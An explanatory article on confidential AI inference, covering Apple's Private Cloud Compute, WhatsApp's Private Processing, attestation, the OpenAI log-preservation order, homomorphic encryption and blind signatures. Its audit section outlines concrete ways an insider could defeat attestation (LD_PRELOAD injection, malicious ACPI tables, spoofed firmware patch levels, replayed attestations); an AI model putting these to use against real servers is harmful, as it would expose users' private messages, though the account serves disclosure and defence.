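# Confidential cloud inference and verifiable non-retention of prompts

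## What a provider can see in hosted AI, and what confidential inference changes

Confidential inference runs an AI model on remote servers so that the people who own and manage those servers cannot read what users send to it. Inference means running a trained model on an input, such as a typed question (a prompt), to produce an output. The largest models need far more memory than a phone or laptop has, so they run in data centres, and users have to send their prompts there. Confidential inference uses tools from confidential computing, a branch of computer security that protects data while a processor is working on it, whereas older kinds of encryption protect data in storage or crossing a network.

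A hosted AI service has a provider, which offers the service, and an operator, which runs the machines. They may be the same company. Confidential systems aim to make the companies involved unable to read or keep prompts, and to let outsiders check that this is so. The best-documented one is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its devices.

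### One prompt through an ordinary service

Suppose someone uses their phone to ask a chatbot about a medical test result. The phone encrypts the question with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, so nobody on the network can read it. But TLS protects the question only until it reaches the machine at the other end of the connection. In a large service, that machine is often a load balancer, a server at the edge of the data centre that spreads requests over many others. The load balancer decrypts the question, and from then on it is readable inside the company's systems.

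The prompt then passes through several more servers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, lists servers that check the user's account, schedule requests, retrieve relevant documents and run outside tools, any of which can affect the user's privacy. The prompt then reaches the memory of the machine that runs the model. If that machine is a virtual one in a rented cloud, the hypervisor (the software that lets several virtual computers share one physical computer) can normally read its memory too, which gives the cloud operator a way to read the prompt. The answer returns by much the same route. Many services also store the conversation so the user can return to it later.

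Many people and programs could copy a prompt while it is being processed. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's technical introduction to PCC, describes some ordinary ways this can happen. An engineer troubleshooting a load balancer may log thousands of requests wholesale. A new software version may start recording prompts by mistake. During an outage, administrators can usually open a remote shell, which is a command line on the live server, and may copy users' prompts while trying to rescue data. Criminals who steal an administrator's password get the same access. Some copying may also be routine. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, reports a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, though no court has ruled on the allegation.

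People probably never read most prompts. But in an ordinary service, that depends on staff behavior and company policy, because nothing in the machines prevents staff from reading them.

### A promise to delete, and a court order

Companies usually answer this worry with a policy. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes a typical one, under which the company erases a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. Some business customers get a stronger promise, called zero data retention, that OpenAI will never log their prompts or the model's answers.

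In 2025 a court overrode the 30-day promise. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, turned down a request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI made no commitment. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

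OpenAI said the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers using its programming interface (API) without a zero-retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein ruled against it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

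The duty ended by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new deletions as of 26 September. It did not release what OpenAI had already set aside. The company had to go on holding that data, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to roughly ninety listed web domains, wherever the user was. OpenAI describes the remaining store as data from April to September 2025, open only to a small legal and security team. (The April start presumably reflects chats that were still waiting out their 30 days when the order arrived.)

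The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over chats that nobody had deleted. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, and on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld orders to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million of them with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs in March. The dispute over preservation continued after the preservation order ended. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was still opposing sanctions and denying that it had violated a preservation order.

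Zero-retention customers were unaffected, which OpenAI says is because it had stored nothing for them and so had nothing to preserve. This is a good argument for not storing prompts, but customers still have to take the company's word that it doesn't. Prompts pass through the provider's machines in readable form. As Apple points out, when a cloud service promises not to log certain data, researchers generally have no way to verify the promise, and the provider itself may have no lasting way to enforce it.

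If a technical limit leaves the server with no working means of writing a prompt to permanent storage or sending it elsewhere, an employee in a hurry cannot break a rule against keeping prompts, and a court cannot obtain past prompts. A judge or a government could presumably still try to make the company write new software that keeps prompts. But if users' devices connect only to servers whose software is on a public list, the company would have to publish the altered version first, and somebody might notice.

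### Why the model needs the unencrypted text

Messaging services such as Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption to keep the operator from reading messages. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the servers pass along data they cannot read. A language model can't work this way because its server has to compute on the prompt. The server turns the prompt into numbers and, at each layer, multiplies them by the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. It can't do this with a prompt encrypted in the ordinary way, because the encryption scrambles the values the arithmetic needs.

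With fully homomorphic encryption, a server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. The user would not have to trust the server's hardware or staff with the prompt. In principle, this makes it a far better solution than anything else discussed here, but it is slow.

CKKS, the encryption scheme that researchers use for language models, natively supports little beyond adding and multiplying long blocks of encrypted numbers and rotating the numbers within a block. Models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots, each of which engineers have to replace with a polynomial. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the polynomial's degree grows in proportion to the range of inputs it must cover, and language models regularly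 produce a few huge values that widen that range. The encrypted data can also go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a compute-intensive operation called bootstrapping.

Three studies from 2026 timed Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, running under encryption. In September, Fan and colleagues (2026) took 366.4 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a comparable task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 takes a small fraction of a second. These times cover only reading the prompt. For writing the answer, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token on a GPU, so a 300-token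 reply would take about eight hours.

A fourfold difference within two months is quick progress, so homomorphic encryption may not stay impractical. But a model with eight billion weights is small. The largest have hundreds of billions to a few trillion, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The paper concluded in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed required, and the 2026 timings don't overturn that conclusion. An alternative is to split the computation among several parties so that none holds the whole prompt. This requires heavy communication between them and, in many designs, an assumption that they will not collude.

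### Decrypting where the operator cannot look

In confidential inference, the server decrypts the prompt, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's other software and its administrators. Many current systems use a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer run as a TEE. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space to it but can read only encrypted data there. However, the pattern of memory accesses remains visible from outside.

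Hardware protection is of little use if the user cannot tell what software is running inside it. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software and settings it has loaded. This hash, called the measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The hardware then puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Sending the signed report to a remote party is called attestation, and a phone can be programmed to release a prompt only after checking such a report.

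The attested boundary is all the hardware and software that attestation covers and inside which prompts may exist unencrypted. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the privacy guarantee to hold: the processor, its firmware, the software that handles prompts, and the chip maker's signing keys. Those keys are usually the root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on them. Anyone who steals one can forge attestations that look genuine. A TEE still requires trust, but it moves some of it from the cloud company's staff to a chip maker and a body of code. It helps if that code is small, but a confidential virtual machine includes a whole operating system, which gives an attacker more to target.

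Attestation is also limited because it establishes which program is running, not whether that program is any good. Gloria Z observes that a user who has verified somebody else's code still has to work out whether it guarantees privacy or guarantees that the company keeps everything. A server running unmodified software that copies every prompt to an advertiser would still pass attestation.

These guarantees are weaker, but the loss of speed is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on H100 GPUs, which shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they presumably have an interest in reporting small losses, though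 the 30–40% figure does not serve that interest.

### Hidden from whom?

A service that "runs in a secure enclave", or TEE, can be set up in quite different ways, some of which do nothing for the user. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner built the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The user, or "data owner", has the prompts. The "service provider" in their paper is the operator, the cloud company that supplies the computers. Each may want to keep its secrets from the other two.

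A system can protect the model's weights without protecting users' prompts, and vice versa. In one design, the cloud company decrypts the prompt before passing it into the TEE, so the company can read the prompt but not the weights. In the end-to-end version, only the TEE can decrypt the prompt. Even then, users have to trust the model owner as well as the hardware, unless they can audit what the software inside the TEE does with their data.

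Gloria Z gives an example of the opposite gap. A user runs a personal AI assistant inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud and uses attestation to check that it is exactly the software they chose. Amazon can't see what the assistant processes. But the assistant uses Claude as its model and sends it each prompt over the internet, so Anthropic receives the text even though nothing has malfunctioned.

| Arrangement | Can the cloud operator read prompts? | Can the AI company read prompts? |
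|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Yes, technically | Yes |
| Model in a TEE, encryption ends at the cloud company | Yes | No |
| User's software in a TEE, model reached over an outside API | No | Yes |
| Prompt decrypted only in a TEE, software closed to inspection | No | Users cannot tell |
| Prompt decrypted only in a TEE, software open to inspection | No | No, if the code and hardware hold up |

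Most chatbot users worry about the company whose name is on the app, and only the last row addresses that worry.

### Apple's five requirements, and the systems in use

Apple is provider and operator at once in the original PCC, so it had to design a system that keeps out its own staff. It set five requirements:

1. Stateless computation: PCC may use a prompt only to answer it. Nobody except the user may have access to it, even during processing, and no trace may remain once the answer has gone back, including in logs or debugging files.
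2. Enforceable guarantees: privacy has to rest on parts of the system that Apple can technically constrain and analyse. A load balancer that could log anything during a repair must never be in a position to expose a prompt.
3. No privileged runtime access: engineers get no special way in, however bad the outage, and no way to create one by loading extra software onto a running server.
4. Non-targetability: someone who breaks into one server must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests towards it. Reaching that person should take an attack on the whole system, big enough that somebody will probably detect it.
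5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run the same software they inspected.

A zero-retention contract already promises much of the stateless requirement, but it offers nothing comparable to the last requirement, verifiable transparency. Without that, users would have to trust Apple to meet the other four.

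Several large services have adopted designs along these lines:

- June 2024: Apple announces PCC, running on servers built with its own chips.
- April 2025: WhatsApp announces Private Processing, for AI features that work on users' messages. Its Incognito Chat came later.
- November 2025: Google announces Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for features on users' devices.
- By June 2026: Gloria Z counts designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, a smaller company selling private inference, as already in production.
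- 2026: Apple extends PCC to Google's data centres, so that the provider and the operator are no longer the same company.

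## How a device checks a server before sending a prompt

A phone using PCC first uses attestation to check what software particular servers, which Apple calls PCC nodes, are running. It then encrypts each prompt so that only those nodes can read it. An attestation is only as reliable as the steps before it, the first of which take place before the server reaches the data centre.

### From the factory to a running node

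During manufacture, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple checks the server again on arrival. Several teams compare records from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks. Those keys depend on an identifier unique to the server's Secure Enclave, the security processor built into Apple's chips. The certificate lets a phone distinguish a server that went through this process from any other computer with an Apple chip. Apple (2026) has also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over PCC provisioning from May 2025 to April 2026.

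When the node switches on, Secure Boot checks each piece of software before running it. Code fixed in the chip checks Apple's signature on the first piece, that software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. After that, PCC runs only programs that appear in a "trust cache", a list that Apple has signed and approved for that specific node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the node is running. The node also prevents programs from generating new executable code in memory, which would be one way around the list.

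Secure Boot shows only that Apple approved the software. If an Apple engineer or a government got harmful software approved, its signature would still be valid. So the phone also needs a measurement that identifies exactly which software a node started.

### How a chain of hashes identifies the software

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same number.

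A server loads its software in stages, so measurement systems commonly keep a running value in a hardware register and update it just before each new component starts:

$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, H(\text{next component}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing two numbers side by side. The value after the last component is the measurement.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand. SHA-384, a common hash function, produces 96 hexadecimal digits. Suppose instead that each component's hash has only two digits, and that each update joins the register's current value and the next component's hash into one number, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00.

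| Stage | Component | Component's hash | Joined number | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bootloader, which starts the operating system | 23 | 0023 | 23 |
| 2 | Operating system | 58 | 2358 | 30 |
| 3 | Program that runs the AI model | 71 | 3071 | 64 |

The measurement is 64, and the company publishes that number. If an engineer adds a line to the operating system that copies every prompt to a disk, the operating system's hash changes from 58 to, say, 19. After stage 2 the register holds 88, the remainder of 2319, and after stage 3 it holds 44, the remainder of 8871. The phone receives 44 instead of the published 64, even though the bootloader and the AI program are unchanged. The loading order also affects the measurement, so loading the original operating system before the bootloader would give 80.

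An attacker could find, in about a hundred attempts, another file for which this toy function gives 64, but the same search with SHA-384 would take too long to be practical.

The altered operating system also cannot restore the expected value once it is running. The bootloader hashed the system before starting it, and the register can be updated only through the formula. To get from 88 back to the expected value, an attacker would have to find an input that hashes to it, which is impractical for the same reason.

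On Apple's devices in general, hardware registers hold the hashes from startup, according to Apple's support documentation. These hashes cover the Secure Enclave's firmware and the signed manifests that list the rest of the firmware and the operating system.

### What the phone checks

Each PCC node has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for the node, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt that data. The Secure Enclave prevents anyone from extracting the private key. The node's attestation contains its measurement and its public key, and a key held in the hardware signs the two together. If the signature covered only the measurement, an attacker could copy an honest node's attestation and send it out with a different public key.

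According to Apple, a request then goes as follows:

1. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer returns a small set of nodes that are probably free.
2. The phone validates each node's certificate and the signature on its attestation.
3. It compares each measurement with Apple's transparency log, a public, append-only list of approved software releases.
4. It encrypts the request, which consists of the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It then encrypts the key to that request separately for each node that passed.

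The load balancers and other machines on the way pass the request along but have no key that opens it.

A node that fails any of these checks doesn't get the key, so it couldn't read the request even if a copy reached it. If no node passes, the phone doesn't send the prompt. Security engineers call this failing closed. It means a mistake in publishing a new release would presumably take the feature offline even if nothing was wrong with the servers.

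In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone to see whether it follows the published protocol. They found that a background program called privatecloudcomputed validates the nodes' attestations and sends the requests. When they made a request fail by using an expired access token, the device reported only that the service was unavailable. A user whose phone had rejected every node would probably see a similar message.

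Users don't see the successful checks either. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device decides in the background whether a task needs PCC, doesn't tell the user, and has no setting for using local models only. In their tests, proofreading stayed on the device, while summarising a text or an email went to PCC.

Some requests now involve more than one node. Apple's 2026 security guide for PCC describes "transitive trust", in which nodes validate other nodes' attestations on the phone's behalf, according to a copy of the guide's contents list on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. The phone checks the first node itself and depends on that node's software to check the rest.

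### The same steps in WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI to summarise unread messages and suggest replies, without letting Meta, WhatsApp's owner, read them. The root of trust is the chip maker AMD, because Meta, unlike Apple, doesn't build its own server processors. The software runs in confidential virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The hypervisor, which Meta's staff control, sits outside the protected area.

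*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attestation works. It is a review of the system by NCC Group, a security consultancy that Meta hired.

Every AMD server chip contains a small processor, the Secure Processor, which starts before the main ones. It measures the software that the virtual machine starts with, including the firmware, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's startup options. A separate mechanism protects the files on the system disk. Once running, the virtual machine generates a new key pair and requests a report from the Secure Processor containing the measurement and a hash of the new public key. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that depends on the individual chip and its firmware version, and AMD issues a certificate for that key.

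The virtual machine then puts the report inside the certificate it sends when a phone opens a TLS connection. This certificate ties a key to a measured piece of software running on a particular kind of chip, whereas an ordinary website's certificate ties a key to the name of a site or company. The combination of remote attestation and TLS is called RA-TLS.

WhatsApp's app contains AMD's root key and a key belonging to Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that runs the transparency log. The app checks that the report's signatures trace back to AMD and that the key in the report is the one the server is using. It also requires a proof, signed by Cloudflare, that the measurement is in the log. Meta says the app does all this before the phone sends any messages. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that the app closes the connection if there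 is an error.

Cloud customers often leave this check to someone else. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes an external system as the verifier. In PCC and Private Processing, the user's own phone does the check, so the user doesn't have to trust another server's result.

The WhatsApp app checks only the first virtual machine, called the orchestrator. The orchestrator verifies the attestations of two other virtual machines on the user's behalf, much as in Apple's transitive trust. It sends the messages to one, which writes the summary, and then sends the summary to the other, which checks that it complies with Meta's standards. Meta told Hess and colleagues that it was exploring ways to pass the measurements of both machines to the phone as well.

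When NCC Group reviewed the system, the summaries came from Llama 3 8B, the same small model that researchers have timed under homomorphic encryption.

### Two reviews before launch

Meta also hired Trail of Bits, the security company where Hess and colleagues work. Six of its consultants examined Private Processing from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent 12 engineer-weeks: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code, internal documents and access to running machines, and they assumed the attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. In April and May, they spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. Their final report is dated 26 August 2025.

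The review left some things out. The team didn't attempt physical tampering, and it didn't examine the firmware from AMD and Nvidia or the services that Cloudflare and Fastly provide. (Fastly runs the relay that hides users' internet addresses from Meta.)

The team found 28 issues and rated eight as high-severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. Meta fully resolved 16, including six of the high-severity issues and all the medium ones, and partly resolved another four. The eight it left open were all low-severity or informational.

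Trail of Bits says in a later article, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. That is a little generous, because Trail of Bits' own report lists two high-severity issues as only partly resolved. One is that outsiders can't rebuild the server software from source code, and the other concerns which AMD chips the app will trust.

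NCC Group's review was larger, taking 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, and its report has the same date. Bakos Lang and colleagues made 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One low-risk finding remained unfixed because of planned development, and Meta accepted the risk of the other four. One of the most notable findings, which Meta fixed, was that the hypervisor could attach extra network connections to a confidential virtual machine, and private data could have leaked through them.

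Trail of Bits and NCC Group both found that Cloudflare's proofs never expired, so an attacker could keep using an old version of the server software after someone found a security hole in it. Trail of Bits rated this informational, its lowest category, while NCC Group listed it among its three most notable findings. NCC Group's view seems more reasonable, since old software with known holes is an obvious target. Proofs for the virtual machines now expire after three weeks.

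Reassuringly, two teams with full access found no sign that Meta could read or keep messages in normal operation. But Meta paid for both reviews, and both describe software that was still changing. Meta has since revised its white paper on the system, most recently on 16 March 2026 according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, so some details may have changed.

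### Four ways to pass the check with a compromised server

Four of the high-severity issues would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still looked valid. Trail of Bits expects other companies' systems to have similar flaws.

A measurement covers only what the hardware or software hashes at startup. If the server later reads an unmeasured settings file, the file can change what the server does without changing the measurement.

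Private Processing's virtual machines read such a file from a disk image that the host machine supplied. The file set environment variables, which are named values that programs consult when they start. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load extra code from any file listed in the variable. Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer could have put a malicious program on the disk image, named it to look like one of Cloudflare's proofs, and pointed LD_PRELOAD at it. The program would have run with full administrator rights and could have sent users' messages out through the logs.

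Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, with almost no punctuation. The general rule is to measure every input or treat it as hostile. Apple has the same problem, because PCC also has settings that can change while a node is running, according to the contents list that ConductAtlas copied.

**Unmeasured hardware tables.** When an operating system starts, it reads ACPI tables, which describe the computer's hardware. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs, which the operating system runs while setting up each device.

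To test this, Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a device that didn't exist. When the virtual machine started, it ran the table's program, which wrote a chosen number to a chosen memory address. Memory encryption didn't prevent this, because the protected operating system did the writing. A real attacker could have used the same method to read messages or encryption keys. The measurement stayed the same because the Secure Processor hadn't hashed the tables. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the tables with an expected hash, and that hash is now part of the measurement.

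AMD sometimes fixes security holes in the Secure Processor's firmware, so a phone should reject chips that still run the old version. The attestation report includes the firmware's patch level, but the firmware itself fills in that field. An attacker who has taken over old firmware can enter the newest patch level.

The patch level also appears in the certificate that AMD issues for the chip's signing key, which the attacker can't alter. Each patch level has its own signing key, and old firmware can't access the keys for newer levels. WhatsApp's app had the patch levels from both the report and the certificate but didn't compare them. In Hess and colleagues' example, an engineer obtains an AMD chip with an old bootloader, exploits a vulnerability that AMD disclosed in 2021 to load malicious firmware, and produces a report that appears fully up to date. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found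 that the check was missing. The app now compares the report with the certificate.

Anyone with a copy of an attestation can send it again, but this normally doesn't help an attacker who lacks the matching private key. WhatsApp's app did not require proof that an attestation was fresh and accepted the same one for any number of connections, so an attacker who extracted the key once could have kept using it with the same attestation.

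Hess and colleagues give an example of an attack that doesn't require access to Meta's servers. Meta engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it, and tamper with its memory to extract the private key. They then install a computer on Meta's network between the phones and the real servers. This computer sends the old attestation, decrypts each user's messages, records them and passes them on. Users still get their summaries, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

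The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The phone sends one at the start of each connection, and the server has to obtain a new report containing it. An attacker would therefore need a working, compromised chip during every connection, which is much harder than breaking into one chip once.

The nonce doesn't show who owns the chip. At the time of the review, the app would accept a report from any AMD chip of the right kind, including chips whose signing keys attackers had extracted and published online. Meta now records the certificates of its own chips in a Cloudflare log. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix because outsiders can't confirm that the listed chips are sound.

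### What a valid attestation proves

If all these checks work and nobody has stolen the chip's keys, a valid attestation proves that a genuine chip of the expected kind started specific, publicly listed software, and that the phone's encrypted connection ends inside that software.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the software is harmless. The transparency log gives researchers a chance to find malicious code, but the phone can't check whether anybody has looked. Hess and colleagues judged Private Processing by a standard they call "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may be present as long as somebody will probably discover it. They thought the version they first reviewed didn't meet even this standard. Changing a single instruction could have been enough to create a backdoor, and one Meta engineer could have made the change in a way that other Meta security engineers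 were very unlikely to notice. Meta has since tightened its records of where each component comes from, but at the end of the review outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete software from source. Dittmar and colleagues report the same limitation for PCC.

Attestation also reveals little about what happens after startup. If an attacker takes over a running server through a bug, its measurement stays the same. Attestation cannot make a server delete anything either. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a PCC node to delete a request, so deletion depends on the software. They also found that live PCC servers accepted access credentials with invalid signatures. Researchers who only read Apple's published source code would have concluded otherwise, because it includes a check for invalid signatures.

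Apple and Meta each write the phone software that checks their own servers. WhatsApp's source code isn't public, and Bakos Lang and colleagues say that confirming the app's behaviour from the finished program would take significant work. A company that wanted to read prompts could try to weaken the check in an app update, but it would probably have to send the same update to many people and risk someone noticing.

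Apple controls more of its system than Meta does. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives PCC's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. With Private Processing, the keys belong to AMD and the log to Cloudflare, so Meta can't forge an attestation or a log entry by itself. But Meta relies on chips that anyone can buy and take apart, whereas Apple's certificates cover only servers that Apple has inspected. Apple's arrangement is probably stronger for someone worried mainly about a dishonest employee or a thief in the data centre. Meta's has the advantage of involving other firms, which matters to someone worried about the company itself, though Cloudflare's contract is with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users.

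## How requests are separated from the person who sent them

A phone's checks confirm that a server started the right software, but an attacker may still have compromised that particular machine. Apple's threat model for PCC includes an attacker with physical access to a node and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware protection and read data while the node is processing it. If the attacker is targeting one journalist, though, a single compromised node among many is of little use unless they can get the journalist's requests sent there.

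Apple gives the example of a traditional cloud service in which every application server has a password for the whole user database, so breaking into any one server exposes every user, including people who aren't connected to that server at the time. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) nodes have no such database. An attacker has to catch a request while a node is processing it, and Apple's non-targetability requirement is meant to stop attackers from doing this to a chosen person.

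Apple hides the sender's identity from every machine that could influence where a request goes, a method it calls target diffusion. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, anonymous tokens replace a login, and the load balancer that suggests nodes receives nothing that identifies the sender. These measures don't remove names from the prompt itself, so if someone asks for a summary of an email that begins with their full name, the node receives that name.

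### A relay between the phone and Apple

A machine that accepts an ordinary internet connection can see the sender's IP address, which often leads to a household or an office. PCC hides the address with a variant of Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), an internet standard. Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, describe the basic version:

1. The phone encrypts its request with the public key of a gateway, the server that receives requests on the service's behalf. It uses fresh key material every time.
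2. The phone sends the encrypted request to a relay.
3. The relay passes it to the gateway without the phone's address.
4. The gateway decrypts the request, gets an answer, encrypts that and returns it by the same route.

The relay's operator knows the phone's address and when it sent a request, but can't read it. The gateway's operator can read the request but has only the relay's address. Because the relay can send many people's requests over one connection, the gateway's operator also can't tell from the connection whether two requests came from the same phone.

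*Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare and Fastly run PCC's relays and Apple runs the gateway. PCC adds a layer of encryption to the standard design. The phone first encrypts the prompt for particular nodes, so when the gateway opens the outer layer, it can read a token and some routing information but not the prompt.

The standard requires different organisations to run the relay and the gateway, but cryptography can't stop them from comparing records. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, points out that relay companies colluding with Apple could identify the sender of a request and route that person's requests to a compromised node. Apple says outside attackers would have to take over both the relay and the load balancer to steer traffic by IP address.

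A dishonest gateway could also link requests to a user even when the relay is honest. The phone encrypts requests with the gateway's public key, and the gateway could give one user a key that nobody else has. Any request that the matching private key decrypts must then have come from that user. Thomson and Wood require applications to guard against this. According to the essay, Trail of Bits found in its review of WhatsApp's Private Processing that Meta hadn't done so. Apple publishes its gateway keys in its transparency log, where a special key for one person would be visible.

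OHTTP also works only for services that don't need to keep track of users between requests. A cookie or login inside the encrypted request would identify the user to the gateway, which the relay is meant to prevent. This suits PCC, which isn't supposed to retain requests anyway, but it would make OHTTP a poor fit for a chatbot that stores conversations under an account.

Someone who can watch both sides of a relay may be able to match messages by their timing, a problem the standard leaves out of scope. In a review of Google's Private AI Compute, NCC Group (2025) found that timing differences in the relay might identify users under particular conditions, but rated this hard to exploit.

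### Signing a token without seeing it

Apple offers PCC free to owners of suitable devices, and the service is expensive to run, so it needs some way to turn everyone else away. A login would do this but would also identify the user. PCC devices instead hold tokens, numbers that Apple has signed and that work rather like admission tickets. (They have nothing to do with the tokens that a language model reads.)

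With an ordinary signature, Apple could record who received each number it signed and look that person up when the token came back. A blind signature prevents this because the signer never sees what it is signing. It is usually compared to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official checks a voter's name on the outside and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot inside.

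The cryptographer David Chaum introduced blind signatures for untraceable digital payments. PCC uses a version based on RSA, a common system for encryption and signatures. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) describes this version in detail. Denis, Jacobs and Wood worked at Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare, which now run the two sides of PCC's relay.

All the arithmetic in RSA keeps only the remainder after dividing by a number $N$. The signer publishes $N$ and an exponent $e$, and keeps a second exponent $d$ secret. The exponents undo each other, so that

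$$x^{ed} \equiv x \pmod N.$$

To sign a message $m$, the signer computes $s = m^d$. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that $s^e$ gives $m$.

For a blind signature, the device first picks a random blinding factor $r$ and sends the signer

$$z \equiv m \cdot r^e \pmod N.$$

The signer raises this to the power $d$ as usual:

$$z^d \equiv m^d \cdot r^{ed} \equiv m^d \cdot r \pmod N.$$

The device knows $r$, so it can multiply the signed value by the inverse of $r$ (the number that gives 1 when multiplied by $r$). This leaves $m^d$, an ordinary signature on a message the signer has never seen.

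A toy example uses $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. The message is 4 and the blinding factor is 2. The inverse of 2 is 17 because $2 \times 17 = 34$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Device | $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ | 32 |
| Sign | Signer | $32^7$ | 32 |
| Unblind | Device | $32 \times 17 = 544$ | 16 |
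| Check | Anyone | $16^3 = 4096$ | 4 |

The final signature is 16, which is also what the signer would have got by signing 4 directly. (It is a coincidence of the small numbers that signing leaves 32 unchanged.)

The signer received only the number 32. A device with the message 5 and the blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32, since $7^3$ leaves 13 and $5 \times 13 = 65$ leaves 32. Every message that shares no factor with 33 has exactly one blinding factor that produces 32, so no amount of computing power would let the signer work out the message from 32. When the message 4 turns up later with the signature 16, the signer can confirm that the signature is good but can't tell which customer it came from.

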